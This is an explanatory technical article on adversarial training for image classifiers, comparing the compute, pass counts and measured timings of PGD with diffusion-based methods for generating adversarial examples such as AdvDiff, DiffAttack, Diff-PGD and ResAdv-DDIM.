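# Why the cost of diffusion sampling limits the use of generated adversarial examples in adversarial training

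## Adversarial training and diffusion sampling

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong but a person still reads correctly. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph of a cat as a truck after every pixel has been changed too slightly for anyone to notice. Adversarial training generates such inputs against a model while it trains, and trains it on them with the correct labels. The model's weights change with every update, so an input that fooled it a thousand updates ago may no longer do so, and the search for adversarial examples has to start again each time.

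Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images, and more recently other data, by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Since 2023, several groups have used them to make adversarial examples that look more natural than the usual pixel-level ones. These examples are attractive as training data but slow to generate. Each takes about twenty to a thousand passes through a large network, and adversarial training needs a new one for each training image at each update.

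### Training against the worst nearby input

The usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each input, training searches a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights so that this worst-case loss is small on average. The search for $\delta$ is the inner loop, and it takes most of the computing time.

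For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually lets each pixel value change by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the budgets for this kind of change on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). These are 8 and 4 brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after changes this small, so nobody has to check its label again.

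Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Run the classifier forwards and backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed step size $\alpha$ in that direction.
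5. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit.
6. Repeat from the second step.

Written as a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a maximum change of 8 per pixel. A pixel that starts at 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Seven steps in one direction would move it 14 levels, so the projection limits the change to 8 unless the gradient changes sign on the way.

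Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, which is how Croce and Hein (2020) count the steps of their own version of PGD in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Ten-step PGD therefore needs ten of these pairs of passes, or classifier gradients, per training image, and the weight update that follows needs one more. Ordinary training needs only the last one, so adversarial training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much compute. Some variants need less, but this is the baseline that any replacement for PGD has to compete with.

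The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on such examples with a large $\epsilon$, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of inputs that the method produces and had no resistance to PGD. Hundreds of steps would mostly be wasted, because the loss levelled off after a small number of PGD iterations. When the researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein later found cases where plain PGD fails badly, and traced them to its fixed step size and the usual choice of loss.

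The outer problem is easier to handle. The attacked images replace the originals, and training proceeds as normal. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

PGD is a white-box attack, which means it uses the gradients of the model it targets. A transfer attack is built on a different model, called a surrogate, and can be much weaker. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. Seven-step PGD against the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced it only to 64.2% when built on a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when built on a copy trained only on ordinary images. These results come from testing rather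 than training, and a week-old version of a network is surely more similar to the current one than a separately trained copy is. Still, they are a reason to doubt any scheme that saves computation in the inner loop by generating its adversarial examples beforehand.

The percentages just quoted are robust accuracies, meaning the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack. It combines two improved versions of PGD with a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest successful change (FAB) and a random search that uses no gradients (Square Attack), and it has no settings for the user to get wrong. An image that withstands all four attacks has been through 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 further queries. Run on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack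 gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was over 10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that it remains the standard tool behind RobustBench. This much computation is practical for evaluation because testing happens once, while the inner loop of adversarial training runs at every update. AutoAttack only tests inputs within the perturbation budget, so a high score does not guarantee robustness to inputs outside it.

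### From noise to image, one step at a time

A diffusion model rests on two processes, one that destroys images and one that makes them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave them the form that most later work builds on, known by the paper's initials as DDPM. The forward process involves no learning. It mixes an image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (the same letter as the perturbation budget, by an unlucky convention):

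$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ runs from 1 to $T$. It is the product of the factors $\alpha_s = 1-\beta_s$ for all steps up to $t$, where $\beta_s$ is the small amount of noise added at step $s$. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$, with $\beta$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step, the original image has a weight of about 0.006 in the mixture, so the result looks like static.

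A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, the denoiser, learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. Training it is cheap per example, because the formula above gives any noise level directly: pick an image, pick a random $t$, mix, predict, correct. Making a new image has no such shortcut. Sampling starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies this update again and again:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad c_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

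Each denoising step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise $z$ scaled by $\sigma_t$. A graphics processor can work on many images in parallel, but the thousand steps for each image must run one after another because $x_{t-1}$ is computed from $x_t$. The steps are small because the method treats each reverse step as a Gaussian, which is a good approximation only when the step removes little noise.

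*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) reports that a DDPM took around 20 hours to sample 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels on one Nvidia 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. A generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator that needs one pass per image, took less than a minute. For 50,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels, the paper's estimate for the DDPM was nearly 1,000 hours, or about 72 seconds per image.

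The same paper introduced the most common remedy, a sampler called DDIM. It starts from the observation that a prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the finished picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

DDIM takes this guess and puts noise back in, but less of it, reusing the noise that the denoiser has just predicted:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t), \qquad s < t$$

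The next step $s$ can be $t-10$ or $t-50$ instead of $t-1$. The denoiser needs no retraining for this, because its training depended only on how noisy an image is at each $t$, not on how it got there. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) gives an example in which taking every second step makes sampling twice as fast and taking every fourth step makes it four times as fast. The sampler also adds no fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise completely determines the final image. An attacker who wants a different image can therefore search over the starting noise.

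Skipping steps costs quality, and the usual yardstick for quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It works by feeding real and generated images through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and recording the activations of a late layer. The mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of those activations summarise the generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ the real ones, and FID is the distance between the two summaries:

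$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better. Heusel and colleagues computed it from 50,000 generated images. With that many images, a thousand-step sampler needs 50 million denoiser passes to evaluate one model. FID measures a collection of images as a whole and doesn't consider their labels, so a generator could score well even if some of its "cats" were dogs, which would be a serious fault in training data.

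With one trained model per dataset, Song and colleagues measured these FIDs. CelebA is a set of faces, here at 64 by 64 pixels.

| Denoising steps | CIFAR-10, DDIM | CIFAR-10, DDPM | CelebA, DDIM | CelebA, DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.36 | 41.07 | 17.33 | 33.12 |
| 20 | 6.84 | 18.36 | 13.73 | 26.03 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 8.01 | 9.17 | 18.48 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 5.78 | 6.53 | 13.93 |
| 1000 | 4.04 | 4.73 | 3.51 | 5.98 |

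On CIFAR-10, DDIM can drop from 1,000 steps to 50 with little loss of image quality, but on the face images the same cut worsens FID from 3.51 to 9.17. Later models need fewer steps to produce good images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses EDM, which needs about 20 sampling steps and reaches an FID of 1.97 on CIFAR-10 when it generates images without class labels.

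Twenty denoising steps can't be compared with ten PGD steps by count alone, because the computation per step differs. Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. A denoising step takes at least one pass through the denoiser, which is often a much larger network. It takes two passes with the common method of steering a sample towards a chosen class, which evaluates the denoiser once with the class label and once without, then combines the outputs. Steering of any kind is called guidance, and attacks add more of it.

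### Adversarial examples without a budget

One reason to accept the extra computation of generating adversarial examples is that PGD can only make small pixel changes to an existing photograph. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu et al., 2018) drops that restriction. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic-looking image for which $f(x) \neq o(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the classifier's label and $o(x)$ is the label a person would give. The image need not resemble any in the dataset. The paper's example is a stop sign manufactured from scratch to fool a car, rather than an existing sign with a sticker on it.

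They produced such images with a GAN by searching over its input noise for handwritten digits that a classifier misclassified. One of the classifiers they attacked had a mathematical certificate that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. The GAN attack succeeded 88.8% of the time. The certificate still held, because it covered only small changes to existing images and the GAN generated new ones.

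Without a perturbation budget, a generated picture is no longer guaranteed to keep its intended label. Song and colleagues had to show each picture to five paid workers and take a majority vote. All the pictures in that test fooled the classifier by construction, and people saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them. For the digit 1, they failed to see it in over 40%. An attacker can ignore these failures, but adversarial training would use the same pictures with wrong labels, and having five people check every picture in the inner loop is not feasible. The attack success rate, the share of attempted adversarial examples that fool the model, does not reveal wrong labels unless somebody checks the pictures.

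### Two uses of diffusion in adversarial training

Diffusion models can supply adversarial training in two quite different ways, and it is easy to run them together.

Some diffusion methods generate images that are already adversarial. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) nudges each denoising step toward making the target classifier give a chosen wrong answer, while the diffusion model keeps generating the right class. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a real photograph, runs DDIM in reverse to partly turn it into noise, and alters that noisy version until the denoised picture fools a surrogate classifier. Both methods use the classifier's gradients to shape the image, so the result is tailored to one classifier with one set of weights. Replacing PGD with such a method would require a full sampling run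 for each image at each update.

In the other approach, the diffusion model generates ordinary labeled images, and PGD attacks them during training just as it attacks real photographs. Wang and colleagues did this with between one million and 50 million generated images. Sampling doesn't depend on the classifier being trained, so the developer can generate all the images before the first update and reuse them as often as needed. The inner loop therefore takes no more computation than before, and the objection that sampling requires too much computation hardly applies. PGD still produces all the adversarial examples, while the diffusion model supplies more data for it to attack. The many good results from this approach are therefore not evidence that adversarial examples made by diffusion improve a model.

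Diffusion models can also clean inputs at test time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add a little noise to each image and denoise it before classification. This adds computation to every prediction rather than to training.

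## How diffusion models are made to produce adversarial examples

A diffusion model on its own generates images that a good classifier mostly labels correctly, so an attacker has to use the classifier's gradient to produce adversarial examples. Published methods use the gradient at each denoising step, in a search over noisy images, or inside an ordinary PGD loop.

These methods vary greatly in how much computation they need, so it helps to count forward passes through the denoiser, backward passes through it, and classifier gradients separately. Ten-step PGD needs ten classifier gradients and no denoiser. A backward pass through a denoiser with frozen weights takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, and it also requires keeping the forward pass's intermediate results in memory.

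### Guidance at every denoising step

AdvDiff, the attack by Dai and colleagues, starts from pure noise and needs two labels. One is the class $y$ that the picture should show, say a mushroom. The other is the wrong answer $y_a$ that the classifier should give. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Draw the starting noise $x_T$.
2. Make two noise predictions for the current image $x_t$, $\epsilon_y$ with the label and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ without it, and combine them into $\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_y + w\,(\epsilon_y - \epsilon_\varnothing)$. A larger $w$ ties the picture more closely to its class.
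3. Take an ordinary denoising step with $\tilde\epsilon_t$, which gives $x_{t-1}$.
4. Feed $x_{t-1}$ to the target classifier $f$ and compute $g$, the gradient of the wrong label's log-probability, $\log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$, with respect to the image.
5. Move the image a little in that direction, by adding $s\,\sigma_t^2\,g$ to it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the picture $x_0$ is finished.
7. Classify $x_0$, keep it if the answer is $y_a$, and compute the classifier gradient once more, this time on the finished picture.
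8. Call this last gradient $g_0$, add $a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\,g_0$ to the starting noise $x_T$, and return to step 2. Do this $N$ times in all.

The constants $s$ and $a$ set the strength of the two corrections, and $\sigma_t$ is the scale of the fresh noise at step $t$.

The size of the move in step 5 comes from a short calculation. An ordinary denoising step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. To favour draws that the classifier would label $y_a$, multiply this Gaussian by $p_f(y_a \mid x)$. Over a small enough distance, $\log p_f$ is close to a straight line with slope $g$, and the exponent becomes

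$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + g\,(x-\mu) \;=\; -\frac{(x-\mu-\sigma_t^2 g)^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{const.}$$

This is the same Gaussian with its centre moved by $\sigma_t^2 g$, so the attack only has to add that shift to an ordinary sample. This argument holds as long as the denoising steps are small. The correction in step 8 is less well justified, because its derivation expands around the finished image $x_0$ as if the pure noise $x_T$ were close to it. The correction also seems to matter less in practice. Dai and colleagues found that more rounds raised the success rate but hurt image quality, and that the guidance in step 5 was already enough for a high success rate, so they recommend a small $N$.

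*Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao) lists 500 denoising steps for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, and 200 for ImageNet. One ImageNet run therefore takes 400 denoiser passes and 200 classifier gradients, plus one more gradient for the finished picture. ImageNet uses $N = 5$ runs, which take 2,000 denoiser passes and 1,005 classifier gradients in total. The printed algorithm has no early exit, but an implementation could easily stop at the first success, so the actual number of runs is between one and five. An MNIST digit takes 1,000 denoiser passes per run.

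The algorithm doesn't backpropagate any of these gradients through the denoiser, which saves a lot of computation and memory. In step 5 the gradient stops at the half-finished image, and in step 8 the algorithm adds the gradient with respect to the finished image to the starting noise, ignoring the denoising steps in between. The ImageNet model denoises a compressed version of the image, so a decoder has to expand it before the classifier can label it. The count leaves out this smaller computation.

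On ImageNet the gradient also enters at a slightly different point. The sampler there is DDIM, which adds no fresh noise, so $\sigma_t$ is zero and step 5 as written would do nothing. The supplement puts the gradient into the noise prediction instead:

$$\hat\epsilon_t = \tilde\epsilon_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_f(y_a \mid x_t)$$

The number of passes stays the same. The factor $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ is close to 1 when the image is mostly noise and close to 0 at the end of sampling, so the formula gives the most weight to gradients from the steps where the image gives the classifier the least information. Dai and colleagues found that guidance had little effect in the early steps, because an ordinary classifier can't label an image that is still mostly noise. They suggest training a separate classifier for the noisy stages. That would be awkward in adversarial training,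 because the target model changes at every update and the separate classifier would have to change with it. If it didn't, the white-box attack would become partly a transfer attack.

AdvDiff may have skipped guidance in the early sampling steps. Its supplement lists a "noise sampling step" range of (0, 0.2] for ImageNet. If this means that guidance runs only in the last fifth of the schedule, a run needs about 40 classifier gradients instead of 200. That is still four times as many as ten-step PGD needs, and AdvDiff also has to run the denoiser. A faster denoiser alone would therefore not reduce AdvDiff's compute to that of PGD.

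*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) also applies the attack during sampling, but uses PGD instead of the calculated shift. At each denoising step, it perturbs the model's current prediction of the finished image to steer the sample towards images that the classifier gets wrong. It can start from noise or from a reference photograph. With a photograph, it uses a map of the regions that matter most to the classifier's decision, leaves those mostly alone and changes the rest. Its reported success rate was close to 100% against the most robust models on RobustBench, but those models' scores cover only small pixel changes, and AdvDiffuser can make larger ones.

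The method runs $m$ PGD iterations in each of $T$ denoising steps, so it needs $T \times m$ classifier gradients per image. With 200 steps, even three iterations per step would require 600 gradients, three times as many as one AdvDiff run.

### Searching for a noisy image

DiffAttack comes from Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind AdvDiffuser. It edits a real photograph with Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. To turn the photograph partly into noise, it applies the DDIM formula with $s$ larger than $t$. Unlike adding random noise, this is nearly reversible: denoising the result gives back something very close to the original. The attack then adjusts the noisy image $x_t$ to raise the classifier's loss on the denoised picture:

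$$\max_{x_t}\; L\big(\theta,\; \mathrm{Denoise}\circ\cdots\circ\mathrm{Denoise}(x_t),\; y\big)$$

This loss has two more terms. The first spreads out the diffusion model's attention so that no region of the picture is strongly linked to the caption. This is meant to help the example fool other classifiers, and adversarial training wouldn't need it. The second keeps the layout close to that of an unaltered copy by comparing how strongly the regions within each picture relate to one another inside the denoiser.

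The sampler has 20 steps, but the attack adds noise to the photograph for only five of them, which limits both the damage to the picture and the computation. With ten steps and no other protection for the layout, the FID was 97.9, compared with 66.7 for five steps and 57.8 for the untouched photographs. (These values come from only 1,000 images, so they are not comparable with the FIDs in the previous section.) With too few steps, the attack could hardly change anything.

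The optimisation runs for 30 rounds. Chen and colleagues do not give a total number of passes, but their settings are enough to work out a minimum:

- Turning the photograph into a noisy image takes 5 denoiser passes. Guidance is off in this phase, so one prediction per step is enough.
- Denoising takes 5 steps with guidance on. Each step then takes two passes, which makes 10 per round and 300 over the 30 rounds.
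- The unaltered copy needs another 10 passes, provided the program stores the result. Recomputing it in every round would take 300.
- After the last adjustment, 10 more passes produce the final picture.

This adds up to 325 forward passes. The gradient also has to travel from the classifier back through all five denoising steps in every round, which adds 300 backward passes through the denoiser. The attack computes only 30 classifier gradients. The real total is higher because the method also tunes the denoiser's stand-in for an empty caption until the unattacked image reproduces the photograph well, which takes extra passes.

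Searching through the full 20-step sampler would take 40 passes per round, or 1,200 forward and 1,200 backward passes in total. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* that such a search may also fool the denoiser instead of the classifier, producing a picture that no longer shows what the caption describes. They blame this for the results of SD-NAE, an attack that optimises through the sampling process. Its pictures had a structural similarity of 0.43 to their harmless counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the method of Hu and colleagues, where 1 means identical.

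Dai and colleagues describe the method in Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (2023), or ACA, as similar to DiffAttack's. ACA skips the backward passes through the denoiser by treating the derivative of the denoised picture with respect to its noisy input as a constant. Each round still needs every forward denoising step and one classifier gradient. Applied to DiffAttack's schedule, this shortcut would remove the 300 backward passes but keep the 325 forward passes.

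### PGD with a denoiser in the loop

Diff-PGD is the closest of these methods to ordinary adversarial training. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, keep the whole PGD procedure, including the perturbation budget and the projection, and change only the picture on which they evaluate the loss:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x^k} L(\theta, D(x^{k}), y)\big)$$

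Here $D$ adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model. Nie and colleagues use the same operation to clean images before classification. A perturbation that $D$ erases does not raise the loss, so the search favours perturbations that survive denoising.

In the main experiments on ImageNet, the attack ran for ten rounds of three denoising steps each, taken from a 50-step DDIM schedule. The diffusion model was unconditional, meaning it works without labels, so each step needed only one denoiser pass. The ten rounds took 30 forward passes, 30 backward passes and ten classifier gradients, and denoising the result one last time added three more forward passes.

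The attack produces a perturbed photograph $x^n$, which stays within the budget, and a denoised version $D(x^n)$, which looks more natural but can exceed the budget because the projection does not apply to it. A trainer who wants the usual guarantee that the label still holds would have to use $x^n$. Even then, the budget in these experiments was 16/255, four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

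The backward passes are mostly unnecessary. Xue and colleagues tried the constant-derivative shortcut, taking the gradient with respect to the denoised picture and applying it directly to the original. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry, so any positive constant gives the same result. The attack still fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on 99.6% of images after ten rounds, or 98.8% with the perturbation budget halved to 8/255, and it ran in about half the time. It needs 33 forward denoiser passes and ten classifier gradients, by far the fewest of the methods here.

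Diff-PGD needs the least computation of the diffusion attacks, but it makes a small change to an existing photograph, as PGD does, and the diffusion model only influences the kind of change. An attack that generates a new image of a mushroom from noise can produce pictures unlike any photograph in the dataset. Diff-PGD gives up this ability, which is most of what made diffusion attractive, whether or not training needs such pictures.

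### Why denoising weakens the attack

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise, and an adversarial perturbation looks a lot like noise, so the sampler can remove it too. This is why none of the methods above can take just one PGD step on the starting noise and leave the rest to the sampler.

Suppose a PGD attack has changed a photograph by up to 16 brightness levels per pixel. Under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, noising the photograph to step 100 of 1,000, which leaves it easy to recognise, shrinks the perturbation to at most about 15 levels and adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 41. The denoiser then estimates the clean picture. It was trained on natural images, in which the fine speckle of a PGD perturbation hardly ever occurs, so its estimate leaves out most of the speckle.

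Xue and colleagues placed a diffusion-based purifier in front of ResNet-50 and measured how often adversarial examples still fooled the classifier. Ordinary PGD examples succeeded only 35% of the time, while the examples $x^n$ from Diff-PGD, which had already been through a denoiser during the search, succeeded 88% of the time. A perturbation can therefore survive denoising, but an attacker has to search for one that does, and this search requires the extra passes through the denoiser.

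Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack without its diffusion model, perturbing the pixels directly for the same number of rounds and with a limit of 16 levels per pixel. This pixel attack reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, the classifier whose gradients the attack used, to 0%. The diffusion attack, run without the attention term that helps it transfer to other classifiers, reduced accuracy to 10.9%. On other classifiers the diffusion attack was stronger, with an average accuracy of 66.5% compared with 74.5% under the pixel attack. Denoising removes the speckle that works only on one network and leaves broader changes that work on several. This helps when attacking an unknown system, but the inner loop of adversarial training has full access to its target, and in that setting the diffusion model made the attack weaker as well as slower.

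An attacker can respond by making the perturbation larger. Dai and colleagues argue that this is what the earlier methods do, since later denoising steps remove part of every PGD perturbation added along the way, and that image quality suffers as a result. Their main experiments on ImageNet fit this account:

| Method | Attack success on ResNet-50 | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 12.3 | 0.94 |
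| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 16.2 | 0.90 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 20.5 | 0.83 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 26.8 | 0.70 |

Precision here is roughly the share of generated pictures that look like real ones. AdvDiffuser, which runs PGD at every step, loses the most precision. Dai and colleagues wrote their own version of AdvDiffuser and had an interest in the outcome, so the comparison deserves some caution. AdvDiff's pictures can degrade too, and they had noisy textures when Dai and colleagues raised the guidance strength $s$ from 0.7 to 10.

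The other response is to repeat the perturbation, so that the sample always contains a recent one that the denoiser has not yet removed. This is one reason AdvDiff applies its gradient throughout sampling instead of once. Repeating the perturbation also limits how far anyone can cut the number of steps, since the attacker can renew the attack at each step, even though the denoiser may also undo it there.

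### Looking ahead to the finished picture

AdvDiff's gradient takes little compute but is unreliable in the early steps, while DiffAttack's is accurate but has to pass through the sampler in every round. ResAdv-DDIM, a sampler introduced by Hu and colleagues, is a compromise between the two. At each step of the attack, it roughly predicts the finished image using a few large DDIM jumps. It classifies this prediction, sends the gradient back through those jumps to the current noisy image, and adjusts that image before taking the real denoising step.

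The method generates two images from the same noisy image, one with the attack and one without, and keeps the distance between them below a fixed limit. If the image generated without the attack clearly shows a canoe, the adversarial one probably does too. Unlike AdvDiff, the method therefore has some protection against wrong labels.

Hu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of diffusion steps, something the other papers do not offer:

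$$\left(\frac{K\,t_s}{T} + 3\right)\frac{t_s}{2} + T$$

$T$ is the number of steps in the ordinary sampler, 100 by default. $t_s$ is the step at which the attack begins, counting down from $T$. The default is 0.75 of the schedule, so $t_s = 75$ and the first 25 steps run without any attack. $K$ sets how fine the forecasts are: each jump covers at most $T/K$ steps. The formula holds when $K$ divides $T$ and $T/K$ divides $t_s$. Of the values from 1 to 4 that the experiments tried, only $K = 4$ meets both conditions, and it gives

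$$\left(\frac{4 \times 75}{100} + 3\right)\times\frac{75}{2} + 100 = 325.$$

The total breaks down easily. With $K = 4$, a jump covers 25 steps. From steps 51 to 75 a forecast needs three jumps, from 26 to 50 it needs two, and in the last 25 steps it needs one, which makes $25 \times (3+2+1) = 150$. The twin takes 75 steps of its own and the adversarial picture takes 100. Guidance takes two passes per step, so 325 steps mean 650 denoiser passes. (That 325 is also the number of forward passes in DiffAttack is a coincidence.)

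The bound describes an unusually easy case, in which the picture fools the classifier without any attack. Before adjusting the image, the method checks the forecast, and it skips the adjustment if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1% or less. The bound assumes that this happens at every step. In harder cases, the method needs gradients to adjust the image. It allows up to ten adjustments at the first step and at each of the last three, and up to three at each of the others, for a maximum of 253. For the same settings, Hu and colleagues' upper limit is 2,295 steps, counting forward and backward steps together.

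For one picture on ImageNet or a similar dataset, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Denoiser passes, forward | Denoiser passes, backward | Classifier gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Diff-PGD | 33 | 30 | 10 |
| Diff-PGD with the shortcut | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| DiffAttack | at least 325 | 300 | 30 |
| AdvDiff, one run | 400 | 0 | 201 |
| AdvDiff, five runs | 2,000 | 0 | 1,005 |
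| ResAdv-DDIM, lower bound for $K=4$ | 650 | 0 | 0 |

The denoisers differ in size, so equal counts do not mean equal running times.

The forecasts improve the attack. Hu and colleagues tested it on a task in which the classifier has to get the broad category wrong, so mistaking a great white shark for a tiger shark doesn't count. Using the gradients of one vision transformer, the average success rate across six classifiers was 43.3% without forecasts, 54.7% with $K = 1$ and 60.1% with $K = 4$. The adversarial images also stayed slightly closer to their twins. But only one of the six classifiers was attacked directly, so the average mostly measures how well the attack transfers to other models. In the paper's step-by-step example, the success rate against the attacked classifier was close to 100% at both forecast settings compared. Adversarial training always attacks the model whose gradients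 it has, so it may gain little from the extra passes.

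## Measured time and memory for one adversarial example

Pass counts don't convert directly into seconds, because the denoisers differ in size. Most measured times can't be compared directly either, because they come from different graphics cards, image sizes and classifiers.

### Nine attacks on one graphics card

The most useful comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who timed DiffAttack and eight other attacks on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory. Each attack processed one image of 224 by 224 pixels. Seven of the nine results are:

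| Attack | What it repeats | Seconds | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | nothing: one pass through a trained GAN generator | 0.01 | 242 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 gradient steps | 0.2 | 302 |
| PI-FGSM | 10 gradient steps | 0.6 | 412 |
| S²I-FGSM | 10 steps with 20 gradients each | 5.5 | 305 |
| NCF | searches over colour changes | 18.6 | 374 |
| DiffAttack | 30 rounds through the sampler | 29.9 | 14,083 |
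| PerC-AL | 1,000 iterations | 44.8 | 197 |

MI-FGSM is close to ten-step PGD. It takes the same kind of signed steps but adds momentum, so each step follows a running total of the gradients so far. DiffAttack took about 150 times as long as MI-FGSM and used about 47 times as much memory. MI-FGSM's time of 0.2 seconds is rounded, so the true ratio of times could be anywhere from 120 to 200.

Attacks that don't use diffusion can also be slow. PerC-AL, which looks for colour changes that people barely notice, took longer than DiffAttack, and NCF, which recolours the picture in natural-looking ways, took more than half as long as DiffAttack. PerC-AL is slow because it runs 1,000 iterations of about 0.045 seconds each. DiffAttack runs only 30 rounds, but each takes about a second, roughly 50 times as long as one step of MI-FGSM. Cutting DiffAttack to ten rounds would still leave about ten seconds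 per image, and Chen and colleagues had already chosen 30 rounds partly to save time.

At MI-FGSM's rate of 0.02 seconds per gradient, DiffAttack's 30 classifier gradients take 0.6 seconds, or 2% of the attack's total time. The diffusion model takes up almost all the rest, so a smaller classifier would hardly speed up the attack.

As with Inception-v3, the extra time didn't produce a stronger attack on the classifier whose gradients the methods used. MI-FGSM reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0%, compared with 3.7% for DiffAttack, 6.5% for PerC-AL and 11.3% for NCF.

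BIA's time of 0.01 seconds excludes training its generator, and its pictures are much worse than DiffAttack's. In a separate test with VGG-19 as the surrogate, BIA's pictures had an FID of 200.3, compared with 63.9 for DiffAttack's and 57.8 for the unaltered photographs.

### Timings on other hardware

Two attacks from the previous section look faster than DiffAttack. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 7.4 to 8.2 seconds per image for AdvDiffuser and 8.6 to 8.9 seconds for AdvDiff on RTX 3090 cards. The images came from NICO++, a dataset of objects and animals in varied surroundings. Switching between four classifiers, including a vision transformer, changed AdvDiff's time by less than 4%, which again suggests that the diffusion model takes most of the time. AdvDiff never sends a gradient back through the denoiser, which may explain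 much of why it looks faster than DiffAttack. But image size, batch size and the number of denoising steps also affect the time, so a ratio of the two papers' times would mean little, even though both used the same model of card.

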